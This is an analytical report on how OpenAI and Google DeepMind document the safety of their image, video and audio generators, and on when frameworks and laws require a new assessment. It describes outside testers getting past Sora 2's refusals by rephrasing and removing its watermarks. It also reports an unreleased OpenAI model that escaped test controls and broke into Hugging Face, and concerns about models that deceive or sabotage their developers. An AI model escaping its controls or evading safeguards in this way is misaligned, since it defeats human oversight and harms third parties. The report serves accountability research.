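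The first disputes were over copyrighted characters. According to 404 Media's *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web*, the app was full of Nazi SpongeBobs and criminal Pikachus within hours of the launch. Cartoon Brew reported that talent agencies and studios warned their clients to opt out. In *Sora update #1*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised rightsholders more control, "similar to the opt-in model for likeness", and a share of the revenue. The Motion Picture Association still objected, arguing in *MPA Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recent Release of Sora 2* (2025) that preventing infringement was OpenAI's job, not the rightsholders'.

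OpenAI had known about this problem for at least a year. In the 2024 card, it banned content that violates intellectual property, described a filter for third-party material, and explained that its prompt rewriting made branded objects generic. The Sora 2 card does not discuss copyrighted characters. Testing a few hundred prompts that named famous cartoons would have shown how readily the model drew them, but the main failure seems to have been in policy, which filter scores would not have revealed.

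OpenAI had put the use of people's likenesses at the top of its list of new risks. The Sora 2 system card promised to block videos of public figures and of any real person who had not opted in. Users still generated the voice and face of the actor Bryan Cranston, who alerted the actors' union. In a joint statement with SAG-AFTRA (2025), Cranston and several talent agencies, OpenAI expressed regret for "unintentional generations" and said that it had strengthened its guardrails. OpenAI could have measured this problem before launch by requesting videos of well-known actors and counting how many of the actors appeared.

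The rule itself had a gap concerning dead public figures. On October 16, OpenAI paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate complained about what the company called "disrespectful depictions", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After 'Disrespectful' Videos* (2025). OpenAI wrote that there were "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures, but that families should ultimately have control. CP24 (2025) reported that estates could now ask for a figure to be left out. The card mentions no exception for historical figures, so its readers would have expected Sora 2 to refuse such videos from the start.

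In November the nonprofit Public Citizen asked OpenAI to withdraw Sora 2. Fortune (2025) noted that OpenAI had restricted depictions of several public figures only after their estates and a union protested.

### Outside tests of false news and hateful videos

In the first days after release, NPR (2025) reporters found it easy to make videos supporting conspiracy theories. When NPR asked about safeguards, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the system card and its ban on deceit and impersonation.

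NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims in the news, ran a more systematic test. Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025), in *OpenAI's Sora*, asked Sora 2 for a video of each of the 20 most recent false claims in the company's database, leaving out six about named public officials. If it refused, they rephrased the request up to twice. They got videos for 11 claims on the first attempt and 16 in total. With so few claims, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 94%, but even the low end is far too high for a product whose rules prohibit deception.

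Three of the successful prompts were about election fraud in Moldova, such as officials tearing up ballots. In 2024, OpenAI reported that a filter for deceptive election content caught 98.2% of forbidden cases in a test on about 500 synthetic prompts. It did not mention this filter in the Sora 2 card. The 2024 score did not predict how Sora 2 would behave, perhaps because OpenAI had dropped the filter or because the filter worked less well on real rumours than on synthetic prompts.

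Rephrasing sometimes got around the block on public figures too. Sora 2 refused prompts that named Volodymyr Zelensky, but on October 10 it produced lookalikes when the testers asked for "Ukraine's wartime chief". The same request failed on October 15 and 16, so OpenAI may have fixed this in between. Similar descriptions of Donald Trump and Elon Musk did not work.

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which campaigns against antisemitism, tested both generations of Sora on the same 50 hateful or extremist prompts. According to ADL's *Innovative AI Video Generators Produce Antisemitic, Hateful and Violent Outputs*, Sora refused none of them and Sora 2 refused 30, more than either of the two rival products tested. However, ADL had shown OpenAI several of the prompts earlier in the year.

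The two tests measured different things, so Sora 2 could score 96.82% for extremism and hate in OpenAI's test and still make videos for 20 of the League's 50 prompts. OpenAI started from videos that broke its own rules, whereas the League chose prompts it considered hateful, many of which used coded references. One asked for a cartoon child in a shirt reading "I love 764!", which looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know that 764 is a network that exploits children. If OpenAI's graders didn't recognize such a reference, the video would not have counted as a failure in their test.

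Reports of violent videos are easier to reconcile with the published score. 404 Media's *OpenAI's Sora 2 Floods Social Media With Videos of Women Being Strangled* reported that in mid-October an account on X began posting dozens of videos of women and girls being strangled. A filter that misses 49 in 1,000 will let through dozens of videos if someone keeps trying, and they need fewer attempts once they find wording that works.

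The protections for teenagers also had gaps. *OpenAI's Sora 2 exposes teens to violent, racist, and harmful content* (2025), by the campaign group Ekō, describes 22 harmful videos that the group made from teen accounts, including role-play of school shootings. This shows that teen accounts could produce such videos, but not how often attempts succeeded. Ekō also found antisemitic and violent videos in the accounts' feeds within minutes of sign-up, although OpenAI had designed the public feed to be suitable for teenagers. OpenAI could have tested its feed filter on stored videos, but not on the mix that the public would later upload and the recommendation system would select.

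### How the watermarks failed

OpenAI relied on provenance measures to address misuse its classifiers could not predict, such as someone presenting a video of a staged protest as real news. To help warn viewers, videos downloaded from Sora 2 carried a moving logo and C2PA metadata, a signed record in each file of how the video was made.

Neither survived well outside the app. About half a dozen websites soon offered to remove the logo, and all three that 404 Media tried did so within seconds. Hany Farid, an expert on manipulated images at the University of California, Berkeley, told 404 Media that this was predictable because the same had happened to earlier generators within hours of their release.

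The metadata could reach viewers only if other companies preserved it. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters posted one Sora video on eight platforms. All eight removed the metadata, and only YouTube disclosed that the clip was altered or synthetic, in a description that viewers had to open. One video is enough for this test, since platforms probably treat similar files alike. The newspaper also found that videos made through OpenAI's developer API had neither a watermark nor metadata. OpenAI had limited the card's promise to its own products, but few viewers would know that.

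OpenAI did not release its tools for tracing Sora videos, so people outside the company had to check clips by other means. Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), in *AI Fools Itself*, removed the watermarks from 20 Sora videos and asked three chatbots two questions about each. ChatGPT failed to identify the video as AI-generated in 37 of 40 answers. OpenAI told them that ChatGPT cannot determine whether a video is AI-generated.

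OpenAI had conceded in the card that there is no single solution to provenance. It reported no test of whether its labels would last, though it could have run its own videos through a removal tool or posted them on the major platforms, as the journalists did.

### Looser rules and the end of Sora

By March 2026, OpenAI had relaxed two of the launch restrictions. All videos carried a visible watermark at launch, but in *Creating with Sora safely* (March 23, 2026), OpenAI promised one only on "many outputs". The company also let users animate photographs of family and friends, after restricting uploads of photorealistic people in September. Users had to attest that everyone in the picture had agreed. This safeguard is much weaker than the cameo system, in which people recorded themselves, because users can lie about consent. OpenAI applied stricter filters to these videos than to cameos and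 always watermarked them when users shared them, but the statement contains no test results for the new feature.

The next day, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. The company said it needed to focus and that demand for computing power was growing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*. The research team would continue to work on simulating the world for robotics. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reports that the closure also ended a partnership in which Disney was to license its characters for use in Sora and take a $1 billion stake in OpenAI. The app cost an estimated $15 million a day to run, according to a Forbes figure cited in Semafor's *OpenAI shuts down Sora gaming app* (2026).

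The Sora app and website closed on April 26, 2026, less than seven months after launch. *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives September 24 as the end date for developers' access. OpenAI did not cite safety as a reason, so the closure is not evidence that the company considered its safeguards inadequate.

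## Google DeepMind's cards for images, video and audio

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, usually publishes a short, separate model card for each generator or variant and rarely extends an old card when it adds a new modality. The *Model cards* index on its website lists more than 50 cards, none titled as an addendum. Google also revises published cards. A revised card can replace the version that readers saw at launch, whereas an addendum leaves the original unchanged.

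Google wrote most of these cards for developers who build on its models, and it describes their contents as "essential, summarized information". The company promised a detailed technical report only "once per model family's release" in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025). Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) contains more information than earlier cards because the company hoped that facts about training data, distribution and intended uses would help developers.

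A Google spokesperson gave Fortune the same timetable for fuller safety reports. An AI governance expert responded that Google might stop publishing separate results for fine-tuned versions, which can behave very differently from the original model. The expert was thinking of versions for coding or cybersecurity, but the concern applies equally to versions that generate images or speech.

### How Google reviews an image generator

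Google DeepMind's *Imagen 4 Model Card* (2025) has the clearest account of the company's process. Imagen 4 is a stand-alone image generator, so Google had no general Gemini model whose safety results it could take over. The review had five parts:

1. Google tested the model during development for violence, hate and sexualized content.
2. Specialist teams outside the development team wrote and ran their own tests of content safety, including child safety, and of how the model represents people.
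3. Red teamers looked for weaknesses. They were "specialist internal teams and recruited internal participants", so apparently all of them worked inside Google.
4. The Responsibility and Safety Council, an internal governance body, reviewed the results to decide on release.
5. Google separately reviews each application that uses the model.

The Imagen 4 card doesn't include or link to results from the application reviews, and neither do the cards for Veo, Google's video generator. This is a significant gap because people use Imagen 4 only inside a product, with whatever filters that product has. Google was also vague about these filters, writing that safeguards "may include" output filters and SynthID, its digital watermark. OpenAI's system cards are meant to cover the product as a whole, including its safeguards.

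The only safety result in the card is that Imagen 4 performed "similar to or better than Imagen 3" in the development tests. Google gave no rate for either model, so readers can tell that safety probably didn't get worse, but not how safe either model was. Google reported more about speed and quality, timing image generators on 1,600 prompts and charting how human raters ranked them.

### Video generators

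Unlike the Imagen 4 card, the Veo cards include a statement on catastrophic risk. Google DeepMind's *Veo 2 Model Card* (2025), published in April, describes the risks from self-replication, tool use, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons as "low". The company's *Veo 3 Model Card* (2025) came out in May, three days after the Imagen 4 card. It reports "little evidence" of risk from the first three and "limited domain specific capability" for weapons.

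OpenAI had argued that a video generator like Sora was incapable of such harm. Google's wording implies that it checked, which is better, but it described no method. It isn't obvious how anyone would test for self-replication in a model that only produces clips. For weapons, testers could request instructional videos and have an expert check them, and "limited" capability might mean that some of the videos were partly right. Google also didn't explain why it reported on these risks for video but not for still images. Imagen 4 had become better at spelling and following instructions, and both help with diagrams.

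Neither Veo card names the *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind's policy on severe risks. The framework is built around Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. These levels play roughly the same role as OpenAI's High threshold.

The Veo 3 card is most specific about bias. When a prompt didn't mention race, the model tended to show people with lighter skin, though Google gave no percentages. The Veo 2 and Veo 3 cards use the same sentence, apart from the model name, to report that Veo's deepfakes were lower quality than those from dedicated deepfake tools. Readers can't tell whether Google repeated the comparison for Veo 3, which added speech and sound that could make a fake more convincing.

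Google probably has the numbers to answer such questions. Google DeepMind's *Veo 3 Tech Report* says that the tests run outside the development team are "standardized by modality" and use data withheld from training. Scores for successive video models should therefore be fairly comparable, and publishing them would show whether each generation was safer than the last.

Google DeepMind's *Veo 3.1 Lite* (2026) is an extreme case of the short format. It refers readers to the Veo 3 card for the safety approach, limitations and acceptable uses. Its only new result is that Google "did not see safety regression" compared with Veo 3.1. The index has no separate card for Veo 3.1, but Google updated the Veo 3 card in January 2026 and may have covered Veo 3.1 there.

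Gemini Omni Flash is harder to classify. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash* (2026), first published in May, describes a video model that "combines Gemini's intelligence with our generative media models". If the model draws on Gemini's knowledge, readers would expect at least a conclusion about catastrophic risk carried over from a parent model. The May version had none and didn't name a parent model. It did report that Google had restricted the model's ability to change what people in a video say while the company worked out how to offer it safely.

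Google updated that card in August. In November, *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Nangia, 2026) announced a successor model that makes and edits 15-second clips at a 30% lower price.

| Generator | Stated parent | Content-safety tests | Safety numbers | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 2 (April 2025) | None | Development and independent internal tests, red teaming, outside experts | None; "low violation rates" | Found "low"; Framework not named |
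| Imagen 4 (May 2025) | None | Development and independent internal tests, red teaming | None; "similar to or better than Imagen 3" | Not mentioned |
| Veo 3 (May 2025) | None | Development and independent internal tests, internal and external red teaming | None | "Little evidence" of most risks; Framework not named |
| Veo 3.1 Lite (April 2026) | Veo 3 | Approach taken from the Veo 3 card | None; no "safety regression" | Not mentioned |
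| Gemini Omni Flash (May 2026) | None | Development tests, human and automated red teaming | None | Not mentioned |

### Image and audio versions of Gemini

Inheritance matters more when Google builds a generator from a general Gemini model, because the parent model contains information that could help someone cause harm. Google markets its Gemini image models as Nano Banana. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) covers Nano Banana Pro, and *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) covers Nano Banana 2. For speech, *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026) describes a model for real-time conversation, and *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026) covers translation and transcription.

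| Variant | Stated parent | Content-safety tests | Safety numbers | Model behind the catastrophic-risk verdict | Words that carry the inheritance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image (November 2025) | Gemini 3 Pro | Development and independent internal tests, red teaming | None | Gemini 3 Pro | "We evaluated Gemini 3 Pro for Frontier Safety" |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Image (February 2026) | Gemini 3 Flash | Development and independent internal tests, red teaming | None | Gemini 3.1 Pro | "likely to perform similarly to Gemini 3.1 Pro" |
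| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live (March 2026) | Gemini 3 Pro | Development tests, human evaluations | None | Gemini 3.1 Pro | "we rely on our evaluation of Gemini 3.1 Pro" |
| Gemini 3.5 Audio (August 2026) | Gemini 3 Pro | Development tests, human evaluations | None | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash | no "meaningful new T/CCL-relevant capabilities" |

All four cards refer to another model's assessment, and none says that the Framework doesn't apply. Google also didn't cite any rule in the Framework that would make a new test unnecessary.

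By early November 2026, Google had listed no image, video or audio generator under the Gemini 4 name. Its model card index had one Gemini 4 card, for the general model Argon. EconoTimes' *Google introduces three Gemini 4 models in November AI update* (2026) names three more models in the series: Neon, Carbon and Hydrogen. The newest specialized cards in the index were for Nano Banana 2.1, Gemini 3.8 Audio and Omni 1.2 Flash.

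### The reasons Google gives

In the 2026 cards, Google mostly compares a variant with Google's most capable general model instead of the model the variant is based on. The names make this confusing. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, for example, is based on Gemini 3 Pro, but its card bases the verdict on a comparison with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Google argues that Flash Live is less capable than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did not reach any Critical Capability Level, even in its Deep Think mode. This sets a sound upper limit if "less capable" covers the abilities that matter for severe harm. But Google published no scores to support the comparison, and a general ranking of capability would not show an advantage specific to speech.

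Google's reasoning for Gemini 3.1 Flash Image is weaker, because it expected the model to perform "similarly" to Gemini 3.1 Pro. If one model is just below a level, a similar model could be slightly above it, so the conclusion is safe only if Gemini 3.1 Pro was well below every level. The image card doesn't give the margin. It is also surprising that an image model based on the smaller Gemini 3 Flash would perform like the Pro model, and Google didn't explain which assessments showed this.

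For Gemini 3.5 Audio, Google wrote that its assessments had found no meaningful new capabilities and no material increase in performance compared with two general models. This claim is easy to believe for a transcription tool, which is only meant to convert speech to text. "T/CCL" in the table includes Tracked Capability Levels, an additional set of levels for some risks. A post by Google DeepMind (2025), updated in April 2026, introduces them.

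Google also updated the comparison as its models improved. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio Model Card* relied on Gemini 3.1 Pro alone for the translation model. The August version adds Gemini 3.7 Flash, whose own card Google had updated two weeks earlier. One advantage of revising cards is that an inherited verdict can rest on a newer assessment.

Google uses similar reasoning for general models. The frontier safety section of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* refers to an evaluation of Gemini 3.7 Flash. This approach saves a lot of testing while the strongest model is below every level. Once that model reaches a level, Google will need to know how much weaker a variant is, not just that it is weaker.

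### Following one verdict to its source

Google's card for Nano Banana Pro does not make clear whether the company tested that model for help with biological weapons. Google writes that "we perform testing following the guidelines" in the Frontier Safety Framework, but doesn't specify which model it tests. Under "Frontier Safety Assessment", it writes that it evaluated Gemini 3 Pro, found that "it did not reach any critical capability levels", and published the results in a separate report.

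The link leads to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, which contains the assessment. In it, Google considers scenarios in which a model helps someone cause harm and estimates how much additional harm could result. For cyberattacks, it focuses on whether a model built into a larger system could make high-impact attacks cheaper. Google also promises to keep evaluating other paths to harm where its models could plausibly give meaningful help.

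Pictures might be one of those paths. Gemini 3 Pro answers in text, while Nano Banana Pro answers in images, and Google advertises that it can use "Gemini's real-world knowledge" and draw intricate diagrams. When human raters compared infographics from different generators, Nano Banana Pro scored 1268 and OpenAI's GPT-Image 1 scored 1087. If Google used the usual Elo scale, a rating system based on head-to-head comparisons, raters would prefer Nano Banana Pro's infographics to GPT-Image 1's about 74% of the time. These ratings measure how good the infographics look more than whether they are correct, and Google lists factuality among the model's weaknesses.

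Google states that Gemini 3 Pro stayed below the levels, and leaves readers to infer that Nano Banana Pro did too. The inference is probably right, for the same reasons as with GPT-4o's images, but Google doesn't explain why the Gemini 3 Pro result applies to the image model. Three months later, in the card for Nano Banana 2, Google explicitly called that model unlikely to reach any level.

For additional details on harmful content, the Nano Banana 2 card also refers readers to the card of its parent, Gemini 3 Flash. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* reports changes from Gemini 2.5 Flash, including −3.1% in a text test and −2.3% in a test with image input, where a negative figure seems to mean fewer violations. It doesn't give the underlying rates, and none of its five automated results measures generated images, so it provides no evidence of how often Nano Banana 2 produces forbidden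 pictures.

### Methods Google could have reused

Google already had ways to test what these models can convey in a new modality. ComplexFuncBench is a written test in which a model books travel through a series of linked function calls. For Flash Live, Google converted every prompt to synthetic speech, much as OpenAI converted written tests for GPT-4o. The model scored 90.8%, up from 71.5% for an earlier audio model. The same procedure would work for written biology questions or requests that break Google's rules, but the card reports no such test.

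Google had experts rate Nano Banana 2's images on educational tasks, some of them from the public benchmark GenExam. Testing for dangerous diagrams would need a similar method, with a specialist judging whether an image is accurate and usable. Google listed GenExam among its methods but left the results out of its tables.

### Comparison with OpenAI's cards

OpenAI publishes far more evidence about harmful content than Google DeepMind does. It gave detailed scores for the safeguards on GPT-4o's image generator. The card for Nano Banana Pro has 16 ratings of image quality, each with a margin of error, but no safety scores. Even the sparse Sora 2 card has scores for its output filters, while the Veo 3 card has none.

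The gap is similar for voice. OpenAI measured how reliably it could catch GPT-4o switching to the wrong voice, while Google only warns in the Gemini 3.5 Audio card that translated voices "may shift after long pauses" or get stuck on one voice when several people speak in quick succession. Google didn't report how often these faults occur. They are probably less serious than imitating the user, but they could lead a listener to attribute a remark to the wrong person.

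Google does somewhat better on catastrophic risk than OpenAI did in its 2025 documents on GPT-4o's images and Sora 2, neither of which states a verdict. In its 2026 cards for Gemini variants, Google named the model it had assessed, repeated the verdict and gave a reason for extending it to the variant. Outsiders with access to both models could partly check that reason by comparing the two models' general abilities. Neither company reported testing whether these image generators reveal dangerous knowledge in their pictures. OpenAI first did so in April 2026, for a later generator.

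## When frameworks and laws require a new assessment

OpenAI's statement that image generation "did not trigger" new catastrophic-risk tests is a claim about its own rules, which are public, so readers can check the claim. The earliest rules were voluntary policies that AI developers wrote themselves. European and Californian rules have since added reporting duties, and California also requires large developers to follow the policies they publish.

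### The 2023 framework and the image launch

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated December 18, 2023, committed the company to testing its models "as often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change", before, during and after training. For example, it would test after a "major algorithmic breakthrough" or when effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) more than doubled. The framework never mentions modalities. OpenAI committed to sharing its reports and decisions with its board and staff, but made no commitment to publish them.

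This version was still in force when OpenAI released GPT-4o's image generator on March 25, 2025. In a February update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described it as the current framework and said it planned to publish a revision later that year. The revision is dated three weeks after the launch.

The launch matches neither example. OpenAI reported no doubling of compute, and it had already shown images made by GPT-4o when it announced the model in May 2024. OpenAI's best defence is that giving customers access to an existing ability does not change the model.

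It is harder to argue that the general phrase, "any non-trivial capability change", doesn't apply. The phrase more likely refers to abilities in the framework's four risk categories than to abilities of every kind, since the policy is about catastrophic risk. On that reading, most of OpenAI's decision holds up, because drawing pictures doesn't help a model hack or act on its own, and GPT-4o's text results made a large change in biological risk unlikely. On the broader reading, photorealistic pictures and readable diagrams surely count.

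Persuasion is the exception, because photorealistic pictures gave GPT-4o another means of persuasion. One of OpenAI's examples of strong persuasion was "a highly polished podcast", so it had more than written arguments in mind. If OpenAI considered the pictures a new capability, the framework called for a test. If it considered them part of the GPT-4o it had assessed in 2024, the original persuasion tests should have covered pictures, but they covered only text and voice. The decision fitted the framework's two examples but not its general rule, at least for persuasion.

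### The 2025 version

In version 2, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the trigger depends on the deployment as well as the model. The framework covers any new or updated deployment with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" whose risks an existing Safeguards Report does not address. A Safeguards Report is OpenAI's internal account of its protections against a severe risk. A Capabilities Report is the matching record of test results. OpenAI gave four examples of covered deployments:

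| Example | Condition | Additions it could cover |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models that OpenAI plans to release | None | A variant that OpenAI treats as a new frontier model |
| Agentic systems | "a substantial increase in the capability frontier" | A coding agent well ahead of earlier ones |
| Changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, including "significant new features" | Existing reports are "no longer reasonably applicable" | Voice, image or video output |
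| Incremental updates and distilled models | "unexpectedly significant increases in capability" | Dated updates and smaller versions |

The third example comes closest to a new modality. Image output is a new and probably significant feature, but it requires a new assessment only if it makes the existing reports inapplicable. OpenAI did not define "significant", "plausible" or "reasonably applicable", and its Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases.

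OpenAI therefore has to estimate how a feature affects risk before it runs the tests that would measure the effect. Some filter is necessary, because a minor change such as a new menu doesn't need a biology assessment. The filter would be easier to trust if OpenAI had to publish its reasons for leaving a feature out. In the framework, OpenAI promises public results only for "major deployments", another term it doesn't define. In its announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised findings "with each frontier model release" and listed Operator and deep research among its past examples. Both are agents rather than general models, so OpenAI seems to have interpreted "model release" fairly broadly.

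The wording has a different effect when the parent model is already rated High. Suppose OpenAI has rated a model High for biological risk and written a Safeguards Report, then adds image output that makes the model somewhat more useful to a novice. The model crosses no new threshold, because the next one, Critical, requires much greater abilities, such as enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new pathogen. The addition could still require a new assessment if it weakened the safeguards. For example, a report that relied on a classifier for written answers would no longer be reasonably applicable to a model that could give the same answers as images.

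OpenAI added in a footnote that models it distils, fine-tunes or quantizes (compresses) from a parent rated below High "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures", unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. OpenAI took this approach a month later, when it kept o3's ratings for codex-1. But a developer may have no reason to suspect an increase, such as GPT-5-Codex's gain in hacking, until it runs a test. The footnote includes no similar presumption for variants of a parent rated High or Critical.

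### The removal of persuasion

OpenAI also removed persuasion from the tracked categories in April 2025. Under the new version, a tracked risk had to be plausible, measurable, severe and impossible to bring about in the same way with tools available in 2021. Its harm had to be immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe harm meant death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

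OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but did not say which criteria they failed to meet. It argued that many of these risks need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It said it would handle them through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

There is a reasonable case for removing persuasion, since a fake photograph rarely kills anyone directly and it is hard to measure how much one tool changed public opinion. But the removal mattered more for media generators than for other models, because persuasion was the only category in which a generator could add to the risk without any scientific or technical knowledge. The three remaining categories are biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI also demoted nuclear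 and radiological risk to a research category, which it studies but doesn't measure for each covered deployment.

After this change, a video generator could become far more convincing without getting closer to a threshold. The Sora 2 card, published five months later, gives no catastrophic-risk verdict, which is consistent with the new rules. If OpenAI had released GPT-4o's image generator a month later, the strongest objection to its footnote would no longer have applied.

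### Google and Anthropic

According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, company policies commonly set out when and how often models must be evaluated, with examples before deployment, during training and after deployment. A company can release a new feature between these stages.

The Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's equivalent of the Preparedness Framework, had more concrete triggers when the company applied it to Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025. These were a fourfold gain in effective compute or six months' worth of accumulated improvements. A new modality would count only toward these totals, so a voice feature that needed little training could fall well short of both. The second trigger improves on OpenAI's wording because it can cover a series of small updates that would each seem too minor to test.

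Google's cards for image and audio variants of Gemini cite no rule on when a variant needs its own assessment, so readers cannot use the cards to check whether Google followed its Frontier Safety Framework.

### Safety cases and the 2026 rewrite

In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped the controls on an internal cybersecurity test and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. The post still linked to the April 2025 framework, which OpenAI had said it expected to update before any model reached that level.

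OpenAI has also begun to use the term "safety case", which in other industries means a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on September 28, says that structured safety documentation should be required before the company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says OpenAI is working on a framework to codify the practice.

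These cases concern training, so they are more relevant to coding variants than to features that OpenAI switches on in a finished model. OpenAI trained codex-1 with reinforcement learning on coding tasks. A similar variant today might need such documentation, depending on whether its training counts as "frontier", a term OpenAI did not define in its initial guidelines.

OpenAI described its wider process on November 18 in *Managing frontier AI risk*. 日本時事新聞's report on the document, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), explains that models pass through three stages: research, use by staff, and release. OpenAI reviews both the model and its safeguards before each move, and publishes a system card when it releases a frontier model. This rule is clear for new models, but adding a feature to a public model doesn't move it to a new stage, so OpenAI still needs the older triggers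 to decide whether the feature requires a new assessment.

### The European code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out how developers can meet their obligations under the EU AI Act. Part of it concerns models with "systemic risk", which include the most capable ones. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company applies these rules. It did not replace the older Preparedness Framework, which "remains the foundation" of OpenAI's approach, according to the company's announcement (OpenAI, 2026).

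For each model that the code covers, OpenAI writes a Model Report on its assessment of systemic risks and the measures it has taken against them. The company undertakes to reassess the model and update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risks "has been materially undermined". It gives three examples:

- The model's capabilities "materially change through further post-training", which could apply to a coding variant.
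- The model's "use or integrations into OpenAI's systems materially increase risk", which could apply to a new modality.
- A serious incident occurs.

The second example doesn't require any change to the model itself. If OpenAI connected an existing model to a live camera and this made it much more helpful in a laboratory, the company would have to update the report. But a new feature requires an update only if it materially increases risk, and OpenAI did not say how large a "material" increase is.

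OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under an appendix to the code. The last exception comes close to officially accepting inherited claims, because the developer can avoid an update by showing that a model is no more dangerous than one it has already assessed. How demanding this exception is depends on the evidence the developer needs for the comparison, for which OpenAI refers readers to the appendix.

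Between full assessments, OpenAI "may" run lighter tests, for example when it releases an updated model, but this wording does not require it to. A converted test would work well here because it takes few resources and allows a direct comparison with the parent model.

The code has also led OpenAI to cover persuasion again, now as a systemic risk called "harmful manipulation", which includes influence operations and election interference. But OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and has set no risk tiers for this category, although it has three each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It believes that monitoring after release may work better than testing before release, so a more realistic video generator might lead to closer monitoring but is unlikely to lead to a new test.

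Even when a developer has to update a Model Report, the public may not see the update. The EU requires disclosure to regulators, whereas California requires public disclosure (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law*, 2025).

### California and New York

California's governor approved *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53; California Legislature, 2025) on September 29, 2025, and it took effect the following January. The law requires developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" (quoted in Goodwin, *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk*, 2025). According to DLA Piper (2025), the report includes the model's release date, intended uses, and supported languages and output modalities. Large developers such as OpenAI must also cover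 their assessments of catastrophic risk.

SB 53 does not define "substantially modified", so it is unclear which additions need a new report. A coding variant is a modified version of its parent, because the developer has trained it further, but there is no agreed measure of when such training becomes substantial. A new modality can be harder to classify, because a developer that switches on an output the model could already produce may not have modified the model at all. The old transparency report would then list the wrong output modalities, but the law would not clearly require a new report.

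The duty to list modalities also covers only outputs, so an addition like GPT-4V, which let an existing model receive images, would not change the list. Because the law applies only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, a developer could release a smaller stand-alone image or video generator without a report.

SB 53 sets a lower threshold for catastrophic risk than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The law's definition starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, while the framework refers to thousands of deaths or serious injuries. A new modality or feature could therefore create a risk that is covered by SB 53 but too small for OpenAI's policy. Persuasion is again mostly outside the legal definition, which concentrates on weapons, cyberattacks, serious crimes committed by a model without meaningful human oversight, and loss of control.

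SB 53 may affect additions to released models more through another provision, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework, comply with it, and avoid misleading statements about their compliance. This gives legal force to triggers that companies wrote as voluntary commitments. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), who assessed 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, observe that new laws increasingly use such documents to hold companies to account. Legal force also gives companies a reason to keep the wording vague, since vague commitments are harder to break. The penalties are modest for companies of this size. Amendments cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million before the bill passed, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

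New York has followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. According to CPO Magazine, California, New York and Illinois have all passed bills requiring developers to put risk frameworks in place. Where such a law leaves the details to developers, whether a new modality needs testing will depend largely on the triggers they set themselves.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

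One of the first disputes under SB 53 concerned a coding variant. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. The complaint concerned the model's new High rating in cybersecurity, which brought duties that earlier Codex models did not have. OpenAI had published a full system card, so a missing report was not at issue.

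When a model has High cyber capability, the Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against misalignment, which might lead the model to deceive its developers or sabotage their work. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI released the model without these safeguards.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards were necessary only for a model that combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. The model's card included this clarification. OpenAI concluded from indirect tests and expert judgement that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy, but admitted it had no definitive way to measure autonomy. The Midas Project doubted this conclusion because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led benchmarks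 for completing tasks autonomously.

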